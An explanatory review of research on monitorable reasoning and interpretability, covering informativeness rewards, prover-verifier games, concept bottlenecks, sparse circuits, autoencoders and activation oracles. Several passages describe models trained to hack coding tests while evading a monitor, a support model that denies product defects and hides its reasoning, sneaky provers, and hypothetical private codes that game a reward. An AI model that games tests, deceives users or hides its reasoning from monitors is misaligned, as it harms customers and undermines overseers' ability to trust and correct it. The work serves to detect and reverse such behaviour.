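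Following instructions means obeying requirements in the prompt, such as a word limit. Training on this helped even when it came late. Xiong and colleagues trained models on the other tasks for 600 steps and then on following instructions for another 600. Qwen3-4B's best score was 0.64 with this training, compared with 0.54 for a version that never trained on following instructions, although the higher-scoring version also had more training overall.

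Xiong and colleagues also looked for the cause of the improvements, which went along with less varied responses and more attention to the prompt. Attention is the part of a transformer that draws information from earlier words. They did not find that the answers depended more strongly on the reasoning, and models that were easier to monitor often attended less to their reasoning when they wrote the answer. Attention is an unreliable guide to what matters in a network, but it is plausible that a model that goes through the prompt more carefully is more likely to mention the hint it contains. The account would then be more complete even if the written reasoning had no more influence on the answer.

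Sivakumaran and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained on correct answers alone. Their models became 2.9 points more accurate but cited hints 1.8 points less often. The two teams used different models, tasks and measures, and Xiong and colleagues had already found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. Xiong and colleagues also found little consistent connection between how capable a model became and how easy it was to monitor, so developers can't assume that monitoring will become easier on its own.

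Xiong and colleagues found models harder to monitor on harder questions, which seems to conflict with the working-memory argument. METR, however, found reasoning very informative when a hint was hard to decode. These results are compatible if ease of monitoring depends on how hard the hint is to use, because a model can follow an easy hint without writing about it, even on a hard question.

### Reasoning that predicts the output

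Anwar and colleagues reward a model's reasoning for being informative about what the model then does. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A weather forecast has high mutual information with the weather if it usually rains when the forecast is rain and is usually sunny when the forecast is sunshine. A forecast of sunshine every day has none, even if it is usually right.

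Their objective is to increase

I(output; reasoning | prompt)

which is the information that the reasoning gives about the output beyond what the prompt already gives. To estimate it, they have the model attempt the same task several times. They take each output and ask how probable the model would find it after the reasoning that came before it, and after the reasoning from each of the attempts:

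reward = [log p(output after its own reasoning) − log(average p(output) after each attempt's reasoning)] ÷ length of output

Suppose one of four attempts answers "B". The model gives B a probability of 90% after that attempt's reasoning and 10% after each of the other three. The average is 30%, so B is three times as likely after that attempt's reasoning as it is on average, and the reward is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If all four attempts contained only "Let me think about this carefully", B would have the same probability after each, and the reward would be zero.

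This reward treats a silent hack quite differently from a judge who looks for unacceptable reasoning. The table simplifies the sorting example:

| What the model does | What its reasoning describes | A judge's score | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a real program | A real program | High | High |
| Prints stored answers | Printing stored answers | Low | High |
| Prints stored answers | A real program | High | Low |

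If a judge scores a description by whether they approve of it, the system can satisfy the judge by changing only the description. The informativeness reward is higher when the description matches the program, and it does not penalise admitting to a hack.

Earlier researchers rewarded a model when a monitor judged it correctly, which also favours a match, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. Anwar and colleagues suggest that a verdict of right or wrong may have given the model too little information about how to change its reasoning. Their own method needs no monitor and no list of bad behaviours, which matters because developers can't always anticipate what they will need to detect.

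The researchers capped the basic reward so that the most informative quarter of the attempts all scored the same, which concentrates training on the least informative reasoning. They also penalised the model for responding to a given piece of reasoning differently from how it had before this training, so that the words would keep their meaning.

### Reversing learned concealment

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. One was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. They used hidden tests to find out which of its programs actually worked. They also trained a version rewarded only for writing more, to check whether longer reasoning explained the results.

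| | Before | Informativeness reward | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hacked the tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 64.4% |
| Attempts that really worked | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Hacks the monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| False alarms on other attempts | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

Before this training, about 85% of attempts were hacks that the monitor missed, compared with about 17% afterwards. The monitor still missed most hacks, but there were far fewer of them.

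Hacking fell even though the reward doesn't mention it. To find out why, Anwar and colleagues combined reasoning from one version of the model with code written by the other. The improvement came mainly from the new reasoning. Even the original model wrote correct code when given this kind of reasoning, but it rarely produced such reasoning by itself.

This is the clearest evidence that a reward on reasoning text can change the reasoning. Anwar and colleagues call this change replacement, where the model switches to different reasoning and behaviour. They contrast it with revelation, where the model behaves as before but exposes its strategy. The reward does not inherently favour either, and the monitor caught a higher share of hacks, which suggests that some revelation occurred too.

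A second test used a customer-support model that had learned to deny product defects and to obscure its reasoning about doing so. After training, the share of conversations about defective products in which it denied the defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the share in which it disclosed the defect rose from 17.3% to 74.6%. A monitor caught 39.5% of the denials before training and 93.1% after.

A third model had learned to shorten its reasoning, which lowered the completeness scores an AI judge gave it. Training for informativeness recovered 56% of that loss on science questions while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. On competition maths it recovered only 24%.

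The method also had some effect on a model that nobody had deliberately made worse. The researchers asked a monitor to read part of the model's reasoning about a possibly harmful request and predict whether the final response would be safe. On one benchmark, HarmBench, the monitor's accuracy rose from 63.8% to 74.6%, weighting safe and unsafe responses equally. The accuracy of a probe on the model's activations also rose, from 71.4% to 80.2%, though activations partly reflect the text the model has just written.

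On these safety benchmarks, the model's written reasoning became a better guide to its responses, because the model less often wrote a plan to comply with a harmful request and then failed to carry it out. The reasoning did not gain any measurable influence over the responses, however. The evidence for greater influence comes from the coding and customer-support tests.

### Can a model game this reward too?

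A model can most easily game the reward by copying its final answer into its reasoning, which then predicts the output perfectly without explaining it. Anwar and colleagues found some copying, but when they deleted the copied answers and repeated the tests, the monitors did almost as well. The advantage also remained in reasoning that contained no copies. Copying therefore doesn't account for the gains they measured, though heavier training might encourage more of it.

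A private code would be harder to notice. A model might learn to write "I'll consider the edge cases" before it prints stored answers and "I'll check the edge cases" before it writes a real program. The model could then use the wording to predict which one follows, but a person couldn't. The reward can't penalize this, because the model itself does the scoring and no human or other model has to understand the text.

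The penalty for changing how the model responds to its own words is meant to discourage such codes. If "consider the edge cases" led to real programs before training, the model now loses reward for using it to announce stored answers. In the coding test, removing the penalty raised the share of hacks caught from 37.4% to 54.5%, but false alarms rose from 3.9% to 20.1% and fewer than half as many programs really worked. In the customer-support test, by contrast, the model trained without the penalty stopped denying defects altogether.

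Anwar and colleagues say that the penalty doesn't rule out hidden codes, and that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. Leaving monitors out of training at least avoids giving the model a particular monitor to evade. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, but Anwar and colleagues saw no meaningful increase in the setting they checked, after controlling for length. They don't yet know whether the gains would survive further training or a determined attempt at evasion.

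The reward can also miss omissions without any trickery, because it counts only information that isn't already in the prompt. Suppose a prompt says that a professor favours B, and the model then answers B every time, whatever reasoning it writes first. B is equally probable after every attempt, so every attempt earns zero, whether or not its reasoning mentions the professor. Similarly, a bank's model that refused everyone from a particular postcode would earn nothing extra for an explanation that mentioned the postcode.

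## What readability costs in accuracy

When Sivakumaran and colleagues rewarded models for reasoning that other models could continue, accuracy fell by two or three percentage points. Readable models for tabular data often lose less. Losses can be much larger when a model has to write solutions that a far weaker reader can check, base its answers only on named concepts, or work with so few connections that a person can trace them.

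### Solutions that a weaker reader can check

Training a model only to get the right answer can make its solutions unreadable. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4-family model this way on grade-school maths problems. The model got much better at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, tackled each question in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

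To keep the solutions readable, they adapted a game that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A strong model, the prover, writes solutions. A much weaker model, the verifier, which took about a thousandth as much computing power to train, judges whether each solution is correct. The prover's instructions tell it to be either helpful or sneaky. Each round goes like this:

1. Train the verifier on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions to problems with known answers.
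2. Train the prover against this verifier. In the helpful role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.
3. Add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data, and start again with fresh copies of both models.

A trick that works in one round therefore becomes a training example in the next, and the sneaky prover has to find another. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya (9), and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna (45). A sneaky solution from the first round multiplies 5 by 9 and gets 36. By the third round, the sneaky prover instead calculated Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is right, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the mistake.

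Ideally, the game would end with a helpful prover that always gives correct solutions the verifier accepts, and a verifier that no sneaky prover can fool, but real models only approximate this.

Accuracy might suffer because of how the reward works. Suppose the helpful prover writes four solutions to a problem and the verifier scores them 4, 2, 1 and 1, for an average of 2. The first solution is 2 points above average, so it earns 2 if it is correct and loses 2 if it is wrong. The other three lose 1 point each whether they are correct or not, so the prover gets no credit for being correct when the verifier can't follow its solution.

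Kirchner and colleagues then tested whether solutions that a weak model can check are also easier for people to check. They gave 75 contractors a mix of correct and incorrect solutions and 45 seconds to judge each one. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that training with the game raised accuracy half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60% with the game and 80% with training for correct answers alone, which implies that the model started at about 40%.

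| Training | Accuracy | How well people could check the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Light training on human-written maths | About 40% | Reliably |
| Correct answers only | About 80% | With nearly twice as many errors |
| Prover-verifier game | About 60% | About as well as at the start |

The legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions instead of correctness alone, was therefore about 20 percentage points.

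The result also depended on the verifier's strength. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover became accurate but its solutions were hard for people to read. When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the prover wrote rambling nonsense. The method seems to need a verifier weak enough to require clear writing but strong enough to recognise a correct solution.

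Kirchner and colleagues tested only one fairly easy set of problems, and they think they may have overestimated how much accuracy is lost by making solutions readable. Their prover had to solve each problem in the same text that the verifier read, so it couldn't make rough notes first. They suggested letting one model solve the problem however works best and training a second to turn its work into a readable solution.

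### One model solves, another explains

Kim and Lee tried this in 2026. They trained a solver, Llama-2-7b-chat, only for correct answers, then left it unchanged. They trained a second copy of Llama, the translator, to rewrite the solver's work so that a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, could check it. In its faithful role, the translator had to keep the solver's answer, while in its sneaky role it was given the correct answer and had to write a convincing argument for a different one.

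| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Llama before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The loss of accuracy from readability almost disappeared. In this experiment, the ordinary game achieved only about a quarter of the solver's improvement, compared with half in OpenAI's, but the models and some training details differed. Kim and Lee also acknowledge that their ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it couldn't reason before writing its proof.

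The result is less surprising than it seems from the numbers, because the translator earned rewards only for keeping the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but they count a translation as faithful whenever its answer matches the solver's, even if it replaces the solver's method with a completely different one.

For a maths problem, it may not matter whether the explanation shows how the solver found the answer. If every step of a proof is valid, the conclusion is true however the solver found it. But someone refused a loan wants to know what the bank's system did, and a letter that only makes a good case for refusal wouldn't tell her.

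The larger risk comes from the solver's mistakes. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and for those the translator had to write a clear solution leading to a wrong answer. In Kim and Lee's proof that the game works in theory, the faithful translator has the same role in these cases as the sneaky one, because both are trying to get the verifier to accept something false. A perfect verifier would reject both translators' solutions, but a real verifier, or a person in a hurry, might not.

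The reward they used in practice only partly discourages this. When the solver is wrong, a translation that is more convincing than average loses more points the more convincing it is, but one that is less convincing than average loses a flat 2 points. With four attempts at each problem, their scaling of the scores limits the loss for even the most convincing attempt to about 1.7 points. The translator therefore always scores higher by making a wrong answer look slightly more convincing than average than by making it look doubtful.

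In one of Kim and Lee's examples, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator works out 42 and 126, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator works out the same two numbers and answers 126. The faithful solution is short and correct, but it leaves out the one step that distinguishes it from the wrong one. Kim and Lee showed that a translator can preserve accuracy, but they didn't test whether people could check these solutions, so they only suggested that it makes the work easier to check.

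### Answers that must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck restricts the computation itself, rather than the text a model writes. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. The network works in two stages:

concept scores = g(input)

answer = f(concept scores)

The second stage, f, never sees the input.

Suppose the network has to tell a northern cardinal from a scarlet tanager. Males of both species have red bodies, but the cardinal has a crest and the tanager has black wings. From a photograph, g gives "red body" a score of 0.9, "crest" 0.3 and "black wings" 0.6. If f adds up the scores of the features that belong to each species, the cardinal gets 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and the tanager 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5, so the network answers tanager. A birdwatcher who sees that the wings are only in shadow can set "black wings"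 to 0, which lowers the tanager's total to 0.9 and changes the answer to cardinal.

Koh and colleagues tested such networks on 200 species of bird, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained the two stages either separately or together:

| Network | Birds identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | About 76% |
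| Ordinary network that also learned the concepts | 83.8% |

The bottleneck therefore lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. The last row suggests that learning the concepts didn't cause the loss, because an ordinary network that learned them without having to rely on them did slightly better than one that never learned them. On knee X-rays, where the network graded arthritis using ten clinical signs such as bone spurs, most versions of the bottleneck were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Radiologists use those signs to grade arthritis, so the list probably contained most of what the network needed.

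### Concepts that carry hidden information

These small losses are reassuring only if the concept scores measure only what their names suggest. Concept leakage occurs when a score also carries other information about the answer. In the example, g might give "crest" a score of 0.31 for tanagers and 0.29 for other birds without a crest. A person would read both as "no crest", but f could learn to use the difference.

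In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues looked for leakage in the same collection of bird photographs. They first gave simple classifiers only the attributes that a human annotator had recorded for each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, whereas widely used bottleneck networks score above 70%. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because the annotations contain errors and yes-or-no labels can't record the degrees of a feature visible in a photograph. But the gap is large enough to question where the networks' extra accuracy comes from.

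Some information bypasses the concept scores in concept embedding models, a newer kind of bottleneck that passes along a list of numbers for each concept as well as its score. When Saralajew and colleagues trained one on the annotations for individual photographs, it identified 67.5% of the birds. A simple classifier given only its concept scores identified 52.2%, and one given the scores rounded to yes or no identified 38.8%, close to what the human annotations support. Someone inspecting the yes-or-no concepts would therefore miss much of the information behind the model's answers.

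The scores themselves can also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Saralajew and colleagues built versions in which each score could depend only on a small patch of the image, and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| What each concept score can depend on | Concepts correct | Species correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
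| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Very small patches also lose legitimate evidence, such as the shape of a wing, so this table exaggerates the effect of leakage. But the high concept accuracy in the first row is suspicious too. To reduce errors, Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a bird counts as having a certain leg colour even if a branch hides its legs. Those labels match what annotators saw in individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network that scores 95.8% on them must often be recognising the species and filling in its typical features.

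Networks trained on these shared labels often used the head as evidence about the wings, body and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. In one test of the concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part of the bird lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a 0-to-1 scale, although the model changed its answer in 19.4% of cases.

This makes corrections unreliable. If the "black wings" score measures something closer to "looks like a tanager", a birdwatcher who sets it to 0 because the wings aren't black will unintentionally mark the bird as not a tanager.

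So bottleneck models seem to retain some of their accuracy by letting through information beyond the concepts. The version with 33-pixel patches let through about as much information as the human annotations contain, and it was nearly 30 points less accurate than the whole-image version. Training the patch version on species as well raised its species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowered its concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. Saralajew and colleagues don't think developers should remove every leak, because 112 attributes can't describe everything useful about a bird. They want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

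Newer methods can match ordinary networks without human-labelled concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) selects a small set of concepts automatically. It equalled the opaque network it learned from on most of the six image datasets tested, came within two points on dogs and skin lesions, and did better on flowers. These accuracy results are strong, but a bottleneck that leaks information beyond its named concepts could produce the same scores.

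*Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) uses ordinary text as a bottleneck between two language models. The first summarises what a student seems to know from 30 earlier answers, and the second uses the summary to predict how the student will do on new questions. In one example, a summary of 128 tokens led to two wrong predictions out of four, while summaries of 256 and 512 tokens led to none, and a teacher could read even the longest in a couple of minutes. One student is weak evidence, but the example suggests that some of the accuracy lost by requiring readable summaries is lost because they also have to be short.

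### Networks with most of their connections removed

OpenAI researchers have tried to make a language model's internal computation readable without naming its concepts in advance. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit connects to many others. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

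To measure readability, the researchers gave each model 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still do the task with everything else frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text about equally well.

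The circuit for quotation marks, which has 12 units and 9 connections, can be described completely in a few sentences. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model uses.

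Gao and colleagues used another circuit to predict a mistake. In Python, a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The model detects this nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. If two open brackets each give a signal of 1, the average is 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers therefore expected the model to miss the nesting in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence for an explanation than plausibility alone.

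Removing more weights from a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. This trade-off is less severe in larger models. Suppose a model has 10,000 units and a million nonzero weights, an average of 100 per unit. Doubling the number of units while keeping a million nonzero weights lowers the average to 50 and gives training more ways to arrange the connections. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, enlarging models this way made them both more capable and easier to read.

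This has worked only in small models. In 2025, Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Qwen3-14B, which is small by current standards, has hundreds of times as many. Gao and colleagues also describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities". Barez and colleagues reported in a 2026 survey that the size limit remained and that sparse training still needed substantially more computing power than ordinary training.

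Researchers also disagree about how much the circuits explain. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that people could interpret a substantial share of the remaining weights individually, far more than in dense models. But *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replicated Gao and colleagues' main results and presented evidence that the circuits don't match the model's "true computations". Such a mismatch can happen because the search favors small circuits that do the task well, whether or not the full model does it the same way. Gao and colleagues did find that removing the circuit's units from the full model severely damaged its performance, and that the full model made the bracket mistake the circuit predicted. Those tests show that the circuits matter, but not that they are the whole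 mechanism.

To avoid the loss of ability, Gao and colleagues also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with small networks that convert each model's activations into the other's. The dense model keeps its accuracy, and the sparse one serves as its explanation. This resembles Kim and Lee's solution and has a similar weakness, since someone must check that the readable model does what the opaque one does. The results so far are preliminary.

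### Tasks that words make harder

Some tasks may be poorly suited to verbal reasoning, however much text a model can write. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of faces, which people recognise easily but struggle to describe well enough to justify the identification. Describing a face can even make it harder to recognise, an effect the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler called verbal overshadowing. In 1990 they showed people a video of a bank robbery, and those who then described the robber's face were worse at picking him out of a set of photographs.

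Ryan Liu and colleagues looked for a similar effect in AI models in *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024). They chose tasks on which thinking aloud or deliberating makes people do worse, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in words first. Reasoning hurt performance in three kinds of task:

- deciding whether a string of letters follows an unstated pattern that earlier examples share;
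- recognising a face;
- learning to label objects when a simple rule fits most of them but has exceptions.

In the letter task, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap, but other models also did worse when they reasoned first. When a rule has exceptions, a model that has put the rule into words may keep returning to it, even though remembering each case would work better.

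Liu and colleagues didn't find the same consistent harm to models on other tasks where deliberation hurts people. People may do badly on some of these tasks because they can't hold enough in mind while they talk, which is much less of a problem for a model that can reread its input.

It is unclear whether the leading models of 2026 still show the effect. They differ greatly from the models Liu and colleagues tested. GPT-6 Astra can solve many abstract puzzles without writing anything first, so it may not need to reason in words on tasks like these. Requiring it to write out its reasoning before answering could still make its answers worse. Letting it answer first and explain afterwards would avoid that loss, but the explanation might not reflect how it reached the answer.

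## Can knowledge without human words be translated and checked?

A model that doesn't have to explain itself while it works can compute in whatever form suits the problem. Something else must then translate its knowledge into human terms, and people need a way to tell whether the translation is accurate or merely pleasing. Kim and Lee's translator had an easier task than most because it started from text the solver had already written. Translating activations is harder because they may represent things people have no words for.

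### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. It chooses moves using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the network for ideas that human players might not have.

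They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the activations. A direction is a list of weights, v, one for each number in a layer, and it gives every chess position a score:

concept score = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + vₙzₙ

Here the z's are the layer's activations for that position. To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines its search had considered. If AlphaZero chose a line because it gained space, for example, a direction for "space" should score higher at every step of that line than in the alternatives. Many lists of weights may pass this test, so the researchers looked for one with most weights at zero.

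This produced far too many candidate concepts, some of them familiar ideas and others tied to a single position. So the researchers tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on examples and tested it on new positions. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

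A novelty test then removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Schut and colleagues collected 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top human games. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild its direction more accurately from the activation patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in the human games.

Four grandmasters then each tried puzzles based on three or four of the remaining concepts. After studying AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, they tried new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

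| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The percentages are consistent with 12 puzzles per stage for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth. The group therefore went from about 13 correct answers out of 52 to about 24, with the fourth player improving by one puzzle.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero's line sent the bishop further up the board, let a pawn chase it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's defences and made a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called the move "clever". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying and two of four afterwards.

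The test is too small to settle much. As a comparison, the researchers had trained the early version of AlphaZero on random AlphaZero positions instead of examples of a concept, but they didn't do the same with any grandmasters. Some of the improvement may therefore come from getting used to the program's style. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

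It is also unclear how far these ideas go beyond human concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old trick; the new element was the sacrifice it prepared. They suspect AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which ideas it treats as relevant to a position.

Still, nobody had to name a concept to teach it. Examples served as the translation, and the players had to use what they had learned instead of saying whether it sounded convincing. This kind of check is easy in chess because the players' moves can be compared with AlphaZero's, and strong players can analyse why AlphaZero's moves work.

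### Splitting activations into features

AlphaZero's concepts came from comparing good and bad lines of play, but a sparse autoencoder needs no such comparison. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary that it learns in training. Researchers use dictionaries with more features than there are numbers in each activation, because they think a language model stores many overlapping concepts in the same numbers.

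If x is the original activation, the reconstruction is

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a direction and each f is the strength of that feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

The first part is the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly.

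Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation (3, 4) from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of 7λ. It can also use 5 units of the third direction alone, for a penalty of 5λ, so training favours the third. Because of the penalty, the trained autoencoder uses slightly less than 5 units, which leaves a small error even in this ideal case.

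*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active, guessing what they have in common, and testing whether that label predicts the feature's activity in other texts. A feature that is active on "Dallas", "Houston" and "rodeo" might get the label "Texas". But if the real trigger is cowboys, the label can still predict well because cowboys and Texas often appear together, and it may then fail on texts where they don't. A feature for something people have never noticed will get the nearest available description or none.

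Researchers can measure what the dictionary misses by replacing the model's original activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features therefore missed much of what the model was using, and labeling them perfectly would not have recovered it.

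### Asking another model what the activations mean

Labelling millions of features takes a lot of work and still produces a dictionary rather than an explanation. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary words.

Each oracle starts as a copy of the model whose activations it will read. The researchers give it a prompt containing a question, for example whether a review is positive, and some placeholder symbols. As the oracle processes the prompt, they add the activations at those symbols. They train the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a model's instructions or about the words that came just before the activations.

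To test whether an oracle can reveal something that isn't in the text, researchers plant a secret in a model and see whether the oracle finds it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 models that other researchers had trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever writing it. They collected activations from conversations that didn't contain the word. Their oracle was a copy of the model from before anyone planted the word, so it had to get the answer from the activations. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another test, a model followed coded instructions while hiding them, and the oracle was right 59% of the time, compared with 52%.

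These oracles often give wrong answers without showing any doubt. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) suggests asking the same question ten times and accepting an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. In a secret-word test, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an answer that met the threshold. Agreement is also a weak safeguard against consistent bias, because an oracle that makes the same mistake every time will still meet the threshold.

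Bauer and colleagues also rewrote the training questions. A language model read part of another model's reasoning and wrote questions about what came next that couldn't be answered from that text but might be answerable from the activations. This change helped more than any other in their recipe. They still call the overall gains in ability marginal, and say that people can often learn the same thing by reading the chain of thought.

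### Reading the model or guessing from the text

An oracle may give the right answer without revealing anything about the model it reads. Suppose the text given to that model mentions the United States, and a researcher asks the oracle which currency the country uses. The oracle could recover the words "United States" from the activations and answer "dollar" from its own general knowledge. The answer would be correct even if the other model had never represented the currency.

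*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by giving an ordinary model the text and the question but no activations. On six kinds of fact used as tests in earlier studies, one model averaged 64% from the text alone, the same as a describer trained to read activations. Another scored higher from the text alone, 68% against 61%. Those tests therefore couldn't show that the describers were reading anything beyond the input.

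A stricter control uses facts that only one of the two models has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained these facts into the target model, the describer or both. They then gave the target model text containing the people's names and asked the describer about them:

| Target model knows the people | Describer knows them | Correct answers | What a faithful translator would score |
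|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% | High |
| Yes | Yes | 15–47% | High |
| No | Yes | 12–50% | 0% |

The ranges cover six attributes and two methods. Lucky guesses probably account for some of the correct answers in the last two rows, since each attribute had at most ten possible values. But the pattern is nearly the opposite of what a translator should produce, because the describers reported what they knew themselves, even when the target model had never learned it.

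Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results from a similar test with their more broadly trained oracles. They paired invented people with real foods and sports at random, so a name gave no clue to the answer. The oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles had never learned these facts, so they must have read some of them from the activations. They missed most of the facts, but the activations may not have contained the rest in a readable form.

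### Turning the words back into activations

Oracles need training questions with known answers, but nobody knows the answers for most of what a network computes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found a way to train without known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction.

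They measure success as

share of variation recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie an average of 10 units from the mean on this scale, and the reconstructions miss by 3, the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. The scores for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

People don't grade the descriptions, so this method avoids rewarding a human simulator, which tells people what they would believe anyway. However, the two copies might develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

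The reward alone doesn't ensure that the descriptions are readable. Without special preparation, some early versions drifted into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore first trained the describer on summaries in which another Claude model imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point in a text. During the main training, they penalised the describer for straying too far from this style. Some of the descriptions' plausibility therefore comes from another model's guesses about how models think, and the researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases.

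Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection, that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose a description reads "a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas". The second copy is built from the model's own layers, so it may work out "Texas" from those words and rebuild the activation accurately. The description would then score highly, but the reader wouldn't learn whether the model had already worked out "Texas" when it produced the activation.

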